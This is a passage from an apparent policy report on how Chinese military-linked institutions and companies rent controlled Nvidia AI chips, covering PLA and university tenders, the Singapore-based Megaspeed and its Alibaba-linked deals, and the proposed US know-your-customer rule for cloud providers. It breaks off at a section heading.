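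Nvidia disputes that this demand matters much. Jensen Huang has said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on US chips, and a spokesperson told The Wire China that China has millions of domestic chips, "more than enough for every military use." McFaul and Bresnick, CSET researchers who have analysed thousands of the PLA's AI-related procurement documents, concede in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* that many of the documents require domestic technology. They say they cannot assess from the documents how much the PLA uses US chips. But in May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen H100s for modelling infrared and electromagnetic characteristics. The PLA as a whole may be able to manage without Nvidia's chips even if individual laboratories prefer them.

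Most of the military evidence concerns requests for chips or purchases of them, not rentals. McFaul and Bresnick found that most requests were for chips to install on the buyer's premises. Much of the reporting on universities also concerns chips that were bought rather than rented. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) counted at least 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutes procured between July 2025 and mid-January 2026. CNN found at least six blacklisted universities that had reported buying restricted Nvidia chips, according to Political Wire's *Blacklisted Chinese Universities Procured Nvidia Chips* (2026). Smuggling or old stock could explain all of these purchases without any use of cloud services.

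Rentals by military-linked universities are now well documented too. In December 2025, Reuters reported that Beihang's cyberspace security school was looking for a supplier to rent it computing power at the level of the H200, a more capable version of the H100. The best-documented case is Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, another of the Seven Sons. It does research on military aircraft, missiles and satellites, and has been on the Entity List since 2001. *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (Baptista, 2026) reports five contracts from 2026 under which the university rented Nvidia computing from Chinese companies.

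In two of these contracts, the university's cybersecurity school paid about 441,000 yuan each for seven months' access to servers with eight H200s, to fine-tune AI models and train them by reinforcement learning. In October the management school bought two H200s for 874,700 yuan. Each rental contract therefore gave the cybersecurity school at least eight chips for seven months for roughly the price of buying one. This partly explains why a university might rent even when it can find a seller.

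Another institute at the university rented at least 24 A100s for structural and fluid-dynamics simulations. Engineers run such simulations for missiles, but also for airliners and bridges. The procurement records contained little about where the rented servers were or how the suppliers had obtained the chips. The university, Nvidia and BIS did not respond to Baptista's questions.

The clearest example of a PLA body renting computing power comes from WireScreen, which reported that the PLA's Joint Logistics Support Force awarded a 20-million-yuan contract for time on AI chips (GPUs) to Paratera, a Chinese company that pools and resells computing power. Paratera is apparently the "Beijing Parallel Technology" that won Tsinghua's tender, since that is a literal translation of its Chinese name. Baptista found a supplier offering Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made for China before the United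 States restricted it, at 10 yuan per chip-hour. At that price, 20 million yuan would pay for about 230 chips running continuously for a year, but this was a framework contract, so the PLA may have used less.

WireScreen's description puts the hardware in a data centre inside China, with the military sending its jobs over a network. Customs officers have no shipment to intercept, but there is also no American provider to question the customer. McFaul and Bresnick found a similar request from July 2024, in which a PLA unit wanted 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer from a supplier able to provide A100s or the older V100s. They do not report whether anyone won the contract. (A core-hour is an hour on one processor core, so the figure does not mean 10 million hours on an AI chip.)

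The evidence that state institutions used American clouds concerns different buyers from the evidence that the PLA rented controlled chips. Reuters named AWS as the cloud for universities and institutes, while the PLA's contract was with a Chinese supplier. Together, they do not document a case of the PLA training a weapons model on AWS.

### How far to trust the tenders

Tenders and awards show what a buyer wanted and which supplier it chose, but The Wire China cautions that an award does not show that the supplier delivered. Planned purchases may also fall through. Zhejiang Lab published a plan to buy AWS services but later said it had not gone ahead.

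Some military notices specify a workload. WireScreen found that in January 2024 a PLA cyber unit wanted A100-class servers able to run hashcat, a password-cracking program. That unit was buying servers for itself, whereas a remote customer can rent the same hardware under a one-line description and change what it runs the next day.

Secret programmes are also unlikely to advertise their purchases. Some buyers' names are hidden in Chinese procurement data, and The Wire China says this generally indicates a sensitive state-controlled organisation. Buyers can disguise the product as well. According to Live in the Future's summary of an April 2026 Jamestown Foundation investigation, some tenders asked for "domestic chips" with 141 gigabytes of memory, which matched Nvidia's H200 but no Chinese chip in production. SUSTech was among the institutions involved. If the summary is accurate, searches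 for Nvidia's product names miss some of the demand.

The records probably understate military use for these reasons, but they give no basis for estimating by how much. They cover private companies even less well, because those companies can often rent without publishing a tender. Journalists' sources disclosed ByteDance's reported deal with Oracle and much of what is known about the far larger offshore data centres that serve Chinese companies.

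All the cases here are Chinese. The investigators relied mainly on Chinese procurement databases and on people in or close to the companies, and neither source was likely to reveal a Russian, Iranian or North Korean customer. Their results are therefore no evidence either way about those countries. Iranian and North Korean users would also have had more reason to hide than a Chinese university did, because of the Treasury embargoes.

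## Megaspeed and the offshore data centres built for Chinese tenants

Megaspeed International, a neocloud in Singapore, agreed to supply the Chinese technology company Alibaba with far more computing power than any of the university tenders involved. Reuters reviewed Megaspeed's internal records, and The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) gives the main entries. They include monthly service agreements from late 2024 worth $14 million to $16 million each, at least 500 times what Shenzhen University paid for its time on AWS. The United States and Singapore are investigating Megaspeed, and on 23 November 2026 BIS added it to the Entity List with six other companies, including an Alibaba subsidiary.

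Accounts of the case often merge two allegations. Megaspeed allegedly rented out chips in Southeast Asia to Chinese companies, which was largely lawful at the time. US officials also suspect it of diverting chips bought for Southeast Asia to China without a licence, which would have been illegal. Nobody has publicly shown that Megaspeed did this.

### How the arrangement worked

Megaspeed began as the overseas arm of a Chinese video-game developer and registered in Singapore in 2015 as 7Road International. According to ABC News' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025* (2026), it took its current name in March 2023, when all its shares passed to a British Virgin Islands company called Huang Le Limited. Huang Le is the Chinese name of Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman who became Megaspeed's chief executive. By November 2023 the records no longer listed her as a director, and her shares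 had gone to an entity owned by Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean businessman.

Megaspeed became an official Nvidia cloud partner that same month, according to a Reuters explainer, AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer blacklisted by US* (2026). It later became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. (Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) puts Nvidia's approval within four days of Megaspeed's creation. That is hard to reconcile with Reuters' dates, unless Bloomberg means an earlier stage of approval.)

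The change of owner may have mattered legally, because a company with a Chinese parent would have needed a licence to buy Nvidia servers for Malaysia. On paper Megaspeed had a Singaporean owner, so it did not need one. Culper Research, a short seller that stood to gain if Nvidia's shares fell, quoted a Megaspeed employee in May 2026 as saying that Alice Huang was "actually still our boss". Even if that was true, it is unclear whether Megaspeed would have needed a licence, because the requirement depends on where a parent company is headquartered, not on the nationality of the person in charge.

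Alibaba has its headquarters in China, so its Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, could not buy the servers without a licence. It could rent them, and the records and company filings describe an arrangement with four steps:

1. Apex signed up for computing capacity in Southeast Asia and paid much of the cost in advance.
2. Speedmatrix, a Megaspeed subsidiary in Malaysia, ordered Nvidia servers. Its largest orders went to Aivres Systems, a Californian company with ownership links to Inspur, a Chinese server maker that the United States has blacklisted.
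3. Megaspeed and its subsidiaries leased space and electricity in data centres to house the servers, mostly in Malaysia.
4. Apex used the servers remotely and paid for the service month by month.

Apex paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance, according to an unnamed Reuters source familiar with the matter. The amount that went to Megaspeed is not public. The source said such prepayments are common between data-centre companies and their customers.

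In return, Apex took security over some of the suppliers' assets. Cheong and Liang (2026), in *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*, found the agreement with Speedmatrix in corporate records. Speedmatrix pledged specified computer and network equipment, along with intellectual property, on 18 June 2024, and the pledge was still active on 11 November 2026. The Financial Times reported that the pledge covered Speedmatrix's entire business, which had assets of 8.8 billion ringgit (about US$2.2 billion) at the end of 2024.

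The pledge gave Apex a claim on the equipment if Speedmatrix failed to meet its obligations. But Apex would presumably have needed a licence to take possession of the chips, just as it would have needed one to buy them.

### What Megaspeed ordered, and for whom

The records contain 110 entries from 2024 and 2025, worth about $13.3 billion in total. The total includes deposits, loans, contract amendments and overlapping transactions, so it is not Megaspeed's revenue. Reuters could not establish which deals went ahead, who ultimately used all the equipment or whether anyone obtained the US licences that some of the deals may have required.

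Some of Speedmatrix's purchases closely match Apex's contracts. In July 2025 Speedmatrix ordered 249 "computing modules" built around the GB300, a recent Nvidia product, for $804 million. At $3.2 million each, these must be full racks of 72 chips. A separate agreement with Apex, worth $1.1 billion, added 44,820 petaflops of capacity for delivery by 28 February 2026. (A petaflop here is a thousand trillion operations per second.) That is exactly 180 petaflops for each of the 249 modules, which is the speed of one GB300 rack on 16-bit numbers. Speedmatrix was almost certainly buying these racks for Apex.

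An order for 2,248 servers with H200 chips also matches an Apex agreement for 2,248 modules. These matches show how the $13.3 billion total can include the same hardware twice, once as a Speedmatrix order and again as an Apex rental agreement.

Apex's deposits nearly covered the cost of the hardware. Two entries from March 2025 record refundable deposits of $2.12 billion for 615 modules and $1.52 billion for 440 Blackwell systems, about $3.45 million per unit in both cases. Speedmatrix's GB300 racks cost about $3.8 million each once $136 million of additional components is included. Culper Research alleged that Alibaba may have financed Megaspeed's chip purchases through Apex. The deposits are consistent with that allegation, but also with the ordinary prepayments that Reuters' source described, since a customer that pays this much in advance finances the equipment either way.

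The largest server orders from Aivres were for 3,450 servers with H100s, 3,066 with H200s and the 249 GB300 racks. Assuming the usual eight chips per server, that is about 70,000 chips, compared with the 4,000 older A100s that USTC sought in the largest university tender. Three of those racks would exceed the TPP threshold in the November 2026 rule.

### Renting chips abroad and shipping them to China

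The rental part of this arrangement was probably legal, since no public evidence suggests that anyone at Megaspeed or Aivres knew of any work for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Many other Southeast Asian neoclouds also rent Nvidia computing power to Chinese clients, as Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026) notes.

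The best public evidence of diversion comes from Shanghai. Bloomberg reported on 27 November 2026 that two Chinese companies had installed Blackwell chips at the Yangtze River Delta Project, a data centre linked to Alice Huang and Megaspeed. The report, carried by The Business Times as *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), drew on loan documents. Shanghai Shuoyao had pledged a GB300 rack, identified by its serial number, as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan ($14 million). Shanghai Kezhan had described a server with GB200 chips at the site when it borrowed 90 million yuan in late 2025, and had also listed 32 servers with H200s.

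Sending Blackwell chips to China has always required a US licence, and President Trump has said he does not want China to have them for now. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, once said Blackwell systems were too big to smuggle. A GB300 rack is two metres tall and can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms.

Bloomberg's evidence that restricted chips reached the site is fairly strong, but its evidence about who sent them is much weaker. Stan (2026) reports in *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* that Bloomberg looked up the serial number in a public warranty database and found that Gigabyte, a Taiwanese company, had built the rack. Gigabyte would not name the first buyer but said it complied with the law. How the rack got to China is unknown, and smuggled equipment often passes through several owners. Shuoyao said that its ties to Megaspeed were "limited to ordinary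 commercial cooperation".

The Shanghai rack's supplier also differs from the one in Megaspeed's records, which list Aivres as the supplier of the 249 GB300 racks. Megaspeed may have bought from other suppliers, so this does not rule out its involvement, but no public evidence connects the Shanghai rack to a Megaspeed order.

Megaspeed's leases are some evidence that it meant to run most of its chips in Southeast Asia. An eight-chip server needs around 10 kilowatts and a GB300 rack around 130, so the servers and racks ordered from Aivres would have drawn roughly 100 megawatts. In May 2025 Megaspeed agreed to a seven-year, $897 million lease of 96 megawatts from YTL, a Malaysian data-centre operator. Speedmatrix leased another 18 megawatts from DayOne, a Singapore-based operator. A company that planned to send nearly all its servers to China would not have needed so much electricity in Malaysia.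 But the leases do not rule out diversion on a smaller scale, since one missing rack would be less than half a percent of the GB300 order.

### The investigations and the blacklisting

US authorities began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, according to a joint statement by the Justice and Commerce departments on 17 November 2026. In February 2025 Singapore opened its own investigation into whether Megaspeed and others had made false declarations when buying servers. *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) reports that US investigators asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, US and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed in Singapore and interviewed Alice Huang, and Nvidia put the company on its internal "no sell" list.

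Speedmatrix's order for the 249 racks is dated a month later. The order went to Aivres rather than Nvidia, which may explain why Speedmatrix could still place it. It is not known whether Aivres delivered the racks. If it did, Nvidia's decision not to sell to Megaspeed had little effect on what may have been Megaspeed's largest hardware purchase.

The New York Times reported in October 2025 that the US Commerce Department was investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's chips, was helping Chinese companies get around American export controls. Singapore police said they were also investigating the company. Nvidia said it had found no evidence that chips had been diverted.

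Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then complained publicly that Commerce had still not put Megaspeed on the Entity List, and asked whether Nvidia had known who its customer was. Commerce added the company on 23 November, according to The Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). The additions cover Megaspeed, its owner Swiftdata, and Apex in Singapore; Speedmatrix and two other companies in Malaysia; and Megaspeed's Thai subsidiary. Nvidia said it had recently formed a committee to oversee export compliance.

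BIS's stated reason for listing the seven companies is a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced computing hardware to unauthorised users or uses, according to the rule as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). BIS did not find that any of them had diverted chips. The companies now need a licence for every item subject to the EAR, and BIS will review applications with a presumption of denial. They will therefore struggle to get new servers or American spare parts, but the listing alone does not stop Apex from renting chips that another company owns.

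We can infer little from the two-year delay about the strength of the case against Megaspeed. Commerce had added nobody to the list since October 2025. Reuters reported in June 2026 that the administration was holding off on listing more than 100 companies, including the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. The timing of Megaspeed's eventual listing suggests that political pressure contributed to the decision.

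Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It said in November that it runs a "legitimate and lawful business", that press claims lacked verifiable evidence, and that it had hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation. In December 2025 it had said there was "no evidence" of illicit transfers. The company says Alice Huang left in August 2025. Alibaba called Apex's listing "erroneous because Apex has never diverted advanced computing chips subject to US export restrictions", and said it would use all legal avenues to protect its rights. No authority has so far found that Megaspeed broke the export rules.

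### Whether Alibaba is a military-linked user

If Alibaba is an ordinary commercial customer, the Megaspeed case is about Chinese companies in general, not military-linked users. US officials have made two main sets of claims that Alibaba is more than an ordinary customer.

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported on a White House memo alleging that Alibaba supported Chinese military "operations" against US targets. Hürriyet Daily News' *Alibaba denies report it helps China's military target US* reports that the memo also accused Alibaba of giving customer data, including internet addresses and payment records, to the Chinese authorities and the PLA. According to The Standard's *White House says Alibaba is helping Chinese military target US FT reports*, the memo contained declassified top-secret intelligence. The Financial Times could not verify the claims, and the published accounts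 do not identify the operations, their targets or the capabilities Alibaba supposedly supplied. Alibaba called the report "completely false".

Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, responded with a more general argument in the committee's press release, *Moolenaar* (2025). He said Chinese law applies to Chinese companies anywhere in the world, so Alibaba must hand over sensitive data when the authorities want it. This is a reason to worry about what Alibaba could be made to do, but it is not evidence that Alibaba has done military work, and it would apply equally to any large Chinese company.

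In June 2026, the Pentagon named Alibaba a Chinese military company under Section 1260H. The Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) explains the decision in two sentences, which state that Alibaba is indirectly affiliated with the commission that oversees China's state-owned companies, and that it contributes to the defence industry because of its affiliation with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The notice asserts a direct affiliation with the PLA for the drone maker Aerospace CH UAV and an indirect one for the computer maker Sugon, but neither for Alibaba. The Pentagon may also have classified evidence, but its public case is not based on any military contract or project.

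Alibaba sued that month. *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department* (Tang, 2026) reports the company's position that it has an independent board, holds no military licence or certification and has no relationship with the state-assets commission. Alibaba accepts that it deals with the ministry, as every company operating in China must, but argues that "a regulator is not an affiliate." This seems a good reply to the public reasons, although it does not address the claims in the White House memo.

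The court has not yet ruled on whether Alibaba belongs on the list. On 26 October 2026 a federal judge granted it a preliminary injunction, but the order only stops the government from denying Pentagon contracts to companies because they do business with Alibaba's lobbyists (Baptista and Chen, 2026, *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist*). Other companies have had more success. The drug-services company WuXi AppTec won an injunction in August that blocked its own designation, and an appeals court ordered a lower court to reconsider the case of the drone maker DJI.

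None of these claims concerns the chips that Apex rented. There is no public evidence that anyone used Speedmatrix's servers for military work, and BIS listed Apex because of the risk of diversion. The Section 1260H designation did not restrict rental, and it came two years after Apex's agreement with Speedmatrix.

Alibaba could use the rented chips to train its own models, but as one of China's largest cloud providers, it could also rent them out again to customers Megaspeed would not know about. Those customers could in principle include a Chinese university or military contractor. A military-linked user could get access to tens of thousands of controlled chips this way, though the case does not show that this happened.

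### Other Chinese tenants in Southeast Asia

Similar arrangements exist elsewhere in the region. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai AI company, was to use about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia. The Indonesian telecoms company Indosat had bought the 32 racks containing the chips from Aivres for about $100 million, close to the price per rack that Speedmatrix paid. INF Tech said it did no research with military applications. Apex also had an Indonesian project, covering 625 systems for about $340 million.

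In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported a much larger plan by ByteDance to use about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia through a provider called Aolani Cloud. The chips in both reports were to stay in Southeast Asia, so these cases are better examples of plain offshore rental than the Megaspeed case, which also involves suspicions that chips were diverted.

### How Malaysia and Singapore responded

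Within a day of the US announcement, Malaysia advised data-centre operators not to host, lease space to or provide services to the seven companies, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026). This goes further than the Entity List, which would not by itself stop a Malaysian landlord from housing servers that Speedmatrix already owns. The advice is not a ban, but operators have commercial reasons to follow it. DayOne, which hopes to list its shares in the United States, began telling its lenders on 24 November that it was moving to end Speedmatrix's lease.

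Without a building and electricity, Speedmatrix cannot rent its chips to anyone. Its servers would be idle or for sale, and the authorities would have to track where they went.

Singapore's response has centred on its criminal investigation. The police looked into Alice Huang's role and withheld her passport in 2025. They suspected she had given inaccurate information to play down her position at Megaspeed, but concluded there was not enough evidence of a crime. They did not investigate her for espionage. Inquiries into Megaspeed and six people linked to it continue, and Liang (2026), in *Megaspeed on US blacklist*, reports that the US investigation is also still open.

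Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said on 24 November that Singapore did not want companies to use it to get around US export controls. His deputy, Gan Kim Yong, said the government was reviewing how to strengthen its rules on illegal trade. Earlier that month, Singapore had complained that it had received only "limited" help with its inquiry into AI chip deals, despite repeated requests to the FBI and the Justice Department.

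## The proposed know-your-customer rule for US cloud providers

US cloud companies do not collect a standard set of facts about new customers. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer (KYC) rule that would require them to establish who a foreign customer is, and who owns or controls it, before opening an account. Banks have had similar duties for decades. The rule would also require cloud companies to report foreign customers that train very large AI models. Commerce has apparently never finalised it, but the department's Bureau of Industry and Security has since attached KYC conditions to some chip exports.

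### From hackers to AI training

The rule began as a response to foreign hackers who rented American servers, launched attacks from them and moved to new ones before investigators could identify them. On 19 January 2021, the day before he left office, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984. His national security adviser, O'Brien (2021), said in *Statement from National Security Advisor Robert C. O'Brien* that the order closed a "longstanding, critical, security loophole". The order, published in the Federal Register (2021), gave Commerce 180 days to propose identity checks for foreigners who open accounts with US providers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS), but Commerce took three years.

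In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order on AI that required Commerce to propose two further duties for cloud providers (Federal Register, 2023). They would have to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with hacking, and ensure that foreign resellers checked their customers' identities.

Both orders drew on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president regulate dealings with foreigners during a declared national emergency. The White House's *Letters to the Speaker of the House and President of the Senate* (2023) tied the AI order to an emergency over foreign hacking that dates from 2015. Commerce could therefore regulate cloud accounts directly, without arguing that renting a chip exports it, but its rules had to address hacking. Some military uses of rented chips, such as a Chinese missile laboratory simulating airflow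 on H100s, involve no hacking.

Trump revoked the AI order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes. That removed the basis for the reports on AI training and the explicit instruction about foreign resellers. It apparently left in place Executive Order 13984, which Trump himself had issued. Four days before the revocation, the White House's *Message to the Congress on Strengthening and Promoting Innovation* (2025) still listed that order as part of the hacking emergency.

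Commerce therefore still seems to have the power to require identity checks and to restrict the accounts of particular foreigners or countries. That power may even extend to resellers' customers, because the 2021 order covers any foreigner who is a "lessee or sub-lessee" of a US cloud product. A 2026 order on advanced AI shares some tasks with the revoked order, but the Congressional Research Service says the new order's oversight of advanced models is voluntary.

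### Which companies the proposal covers

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would apply to any US person that offers infrastructure as a service (IaaS). US persons include companies organised under US law, their foreign branches and anyone located in the United States. The definition of IaaS covers virtual machines, whole physical servers and free trials. It also covers services that have little to do with AI, such as networks that store copies of websites close to their visitors. A service counts as IaaS only if the customer can run software it chooses, so access to a chatbot would not count.

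BIS left foreign subsidiaries of US providers out of the proposed rule after commenters argued that the 2021 order did not reach them. This could be a large gap, because a global cloud company may sign contracts through local subsidiaries. For example, a customer of an American company's Singapore subsidiary might not have to identify itself, though a customer of its Singapore branch would. The rule could still cover the subsidiary as a reseller if it sold capacity from an account with its parent.

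American resellers would count as providers and need their own identity checks, although they could adopt the procedures of the company whose capacity they sell. A foreign reseller is a foreigner who opens an account to pass some or all of the service on to others. BIS proposed to regulate these resellers through American providers rather than directly, by allowing providers to do business only with foreign resellers that ran compliant checks. A provider that knew a reseller had not fixed a problem would have 30 days to end the relationship.

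### Identifying the customer

Each provider would have to write and follow a Customer Identification Program. It would begin by finding out whether the customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons. If they were, the rest of the rule would not apply, unless the account later acquired a foreign owner or the customer resold the service to a foreigner. For foreign customers and owners, the provider would have to collect at least:

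- the customer's name, address and the places from which it will use the service
- for an organisation, the country or state under whose law it exists and the names of its beneficial owners
- the means and source of payment, such as a card number or a cryptocurrency wallet
- an email address and telephone number
- the internet addresses from which the customer uses or administers the account, with the date and time of each use

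The 2021 order (Federal Register, 2021) also lists national identification numbers. BIS dropped them because it thought checking them would be too burdensome and would not be necessary to establish identity.

The provider would then have to verify the customer's information, using documents, other methods or both, until it had a "reasonable belief" that it knew the customer's true identity. BIS left the choice of method to each provider. A company with ten corporate customers might ask for incorporation papers, while a hyperscale operator would presumably rely on automated checks. Either method might miss a well-made false identity. The programme would also have to set out when the provider would refuse, restrict or close the account of a customer it could not verify.

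A beneficial owner is the person who ultimately owns or controls a company, even if the account is in another name. BIS proposed to include any individual who owns or controls at least 25 percent of the customer, or who exercises "substantial control" over it. If Megaspeed had opened an account with an American provider in 2024, Tan Yong Pong, the Singaporean businessman in Megaspeed's records, would probably have met the ownership test. Alice Huang would also have counted, under the control test, if she was still in charge, as a short seller's source claimed. But BIS did not define substantial control, and asked the public what it should mean.

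The definition of a beneficial owner fits public bodies poorly. A state university has no shareholders, so its beneficial owner would presumably be whoever runs it, and a cloud provider would learn little about the university's military work from that person's name.

The proposal also does not require providers to refuse anyone because of their identity. An American provider could verify that a customer was on the Entity List and still rent it a cluster. The records were mainly meant to help law enforcement investigators find out, after an attack, who had used a server. Providers would have to keep them for two years after an account was closed or last used.

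Identifying customers could still have made access harder for some military users, because a provider that had verified its customer as a military-intelligence unit could no longer claim ignorance as protection under the EAR.

### Certification, exemptions and special measures

Providers would certify their programmes to Commerce every year. The certification would include the number of customers, a list of foreign resellers, the provider's tools for detecting hacking and large training runs, and the number of foreign accounts it has not verified. For each unverified account, the provider would have to give the date on which it will shut the account if the customer remains unverified. It would not have to name its customers. Commerce could demand a copy of any programme within ten days, assess the provider's compliance or request an audit.

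A provider could apply to replace the identification programme with a programme for deterring abuse. Under that programme, it would look for "red flags", such as suspicious identity documents, unusual account activity or complaints from victims, and respond by contacting the customer, closing the account or calling the police. The Secretary of Commerce would decide whether to grant the exemption based on factors including how well the provider supervised its resellers, whether it cooperated with investigators and whether it joined other providers in sharing data about abuse. Exempt providers would still have to report large training runs.

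Exempting cloud providers from verifying customers if they watch for red flags may be sensible for catching hackers, since attacks often leave technical traces. It works much less well for keeping chips from military users, because BIS defined red flags as signs of hacking, and a university that trains a model on rented H100s may not produce any. If the largest cloud companies had won exemptions, many of the accounts that most interest export-control officials could have gone unverified.

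The proposal would let the Secretary cut customers off through two "special measures". Under the first, the Secretary could ban or set conditions on accounts held by foreigners in a particular country, if a significant number of people there used or resold US cloud services for hacking. Under the second, the Secretary could act against an individual foreigner or company with a pattern of such conduct. Before using either measure, the Secretary would have to consult other departments and weigh the harm to US providers and legitimate business.

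A special measure would last for up to a year unless Commerce extended it, and providers would have at least 180 days to comply. (The proposal's introduction gives 30 days before measures take effect, but the text of the rule gives providers 180.) That delay is long by the standards of cloud rental. Northwestern Polytechnical University rented its H200 servers for seven months, so a similar customer could use most of its contract before the ban applied. The grounds for a measure are also narrow. The Secretary could not use one against the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC) merely for its alleged involvement in China's nuclear programme.

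The maximum civil penalty for a violation is $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. An American provider could therefore face a penalty of $30 million on a monthly contract worth $15 million, about the size of some of Apex's agreements with Megaspeed. Wilful violations are crimes punishable by fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

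### Reports on large training runs

The AI part of the proposal would require a provider to notify Commerce when it knew of a transaction, by or for a foreign person, that could result in the training of a large model with capabilities useful for hacking. "Knowledge" has the same meaning as in the EAR. Neither the provider nor the customer would need permission for the training.

BIS planned to publish the technical definition of such a model separately and update it as AI advanced. Until it did, the 2023 AI order supplied a default test with two parts:

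1. The training run uses more than 10^26 operations.
2. It takes place on a cluster with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second, in a single data centre, with network connections of over 100 gigabits per second between the machines.

Both thresholds are very high. An H100 at its 16-bit peak does about 8.5 × 10^19 operations a day, so reaching the first one would take:

10^26 ÷ (8.5 × 10^19) ≈ 1.2 million chip-days

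If the chips average 40 percent of their peak speed, which is typical of large training runs, this becomes about 2.9 million chip-days, or 32,500 H100s running for 90 days. The second threshold corresponds to about 100,000 H100s, roughly 130 times the data-centre threshold in the November 2026 rule.

Even Megaspeed might not have qualified. If it had put all the servers from its three largest Aivres orders in one building, their combined 16-bit speed would have been about 9.6 × 10^19 operations per second, just below the threshold. Counting 8-bit operations would have put them above it, and the executive order did not specify which to count. The 4,000 A100s that USTC sought would have had little more than 1 percent of the required speed.

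The lower threshold of 10^23 operations that often appears alongside these figures belonged to a different duty. The AI order also required companies developing powerful "dual-use" models to tell the government about their training and safety testing. That duty applied above 10^26 operations for models in general, and above 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The law firm Covington's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023) links this duty to the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial production for national defence.

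The lower threshold, 10^23 operations, reflected concern about biological weapons. A small customer could reach it, since a hundred H100s averaging 40 percent of peak speed would do that many operations in about a month. But the default test for cloud providers had no biological threshold, so a foreign customer could have trained a biological model of this size on an American cloud without the provider having to report it.

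A provider would have to report within 15 days of the transaction or of learning about it. The report would identify the customer and its ultimate beneficial owner, and include the same payment and contact details that the identification programme requires. It would also give the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates, the type of chip, the security arrangements for the finished model's weights, and any relevant breaches in the previous four years. Foreign resellers would have 15 days to report to their American provider, which would have to pass the report to Commerce within 30 days of the transaction.

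BIS gave several examples of reportable deals. In one, an American company invests in a foreign firm partly with cloud credits, and has reason to believe the firm will use them to train such a model. In another, an American company trains a model for a foreign client on equipment in someone else's building, and has to file the report because it does the training. A project that starts out too small to report can also become reportable if the plans change.

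### Objections and costs

In the proposal, BIS responded to 21 comments from 2021, when it first asked how to carry out Executive Order 13984. Many commenters supported record-keeping, but some doubted that identity checks would work because they thought hackers could get round them. The proposal would let providers match their checks to the risk, which makes the rule easier to comply with but does not really answer this objection. The objection is stronger for a state weapons programme, which can put more money and time into a false identity than most criminals can.

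Other commenters warned that the threat of special measures would drive foreign customers to non-American clouds. BIS responded with a requirement that the Secretary consider the competitive harm to US providers before imposing a measure. Identity checks could also drive customers away, though on a smaller scale. A hacker, or a German company nervous about American access to its data, could move to a Singaporean provider to avoid disclosing its owners.

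Some commenters wanted BIS to respect the European Union's data protection law and California's privacy law, and to avoid disrupting US talks with other countries on data flows. Others wanted the rule to give investigators better access to records of who owns internet domains, which had become harder to get since the European law took effect. BIS said it had tried to make the proposal consistent with these privacy laws, and that the information was either unprotected or covered by exemptions. It gave no detailed legal analysis, and a European regulator might disagree.

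Commenters also disagreed about exemptions. Many hoped that companies with good security practices could avoid the compliance costs, while others thought any exemption would defeat the purpose of the order. As a compromise, BIS proposed exempting companies that run an abuse-deterrence programme.

BIS estimated that the rule would cost companies between about $270,000 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide largely because BIS did not know how many companies resell cloud services. The low estimate is based on 25 providers, and the high one adds all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers, whether or not they sell cloud services. Both estimates assume that checking a new customer takes a manager about 20 minutes and costs $39.

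The low estimate is hard to believe because it assumes that 20 companies each open 100 accounts a year that need checking, or only 2,000 for the whole American cloud industry. The high estimate assumes 1,000 accounts per company, which is probably still too few for the largest providers and too many for most small resellers. Neither estimate includes the cost of checking existing accounts or the costs to foreign resellers. BIS also could not put a dollar value on the benefits.

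The cost per customer is more informative than the totals. Shenzhen University paid about $28,000 to use AWS, so even a check that cost ten times BIS's estimate would have added less than 2 percent to the price. Checks are a much larger burden for providers that rent out small servers for a few dollars a month. Limiting the rule to large rentals of AI chips would avoid much of the expense, but it would do little about hackers, who rarely need H100 clusters.

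### The proposal's status

BIS took comments on the proposal until 29 April 2024, and no final rule appears to have followed. FR Tracker's entry for the proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), does not link it to a final rule, but the tracker is an automated index of Federal Register documents and can miss some. Commerce could not simply adopt the whole text now, because the AI order that supported the training reports has been revoked, but it could probably still adopt the identity checks under the 2021 order.

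Because the proposed rule is not binding, American cloud providers seem to have no general federal duty as of late 2026 to verify who their foreign customers are, although sanctions law gives them strong reasons to check names against the SDN list.

### Customer checks as a condition of getting chips

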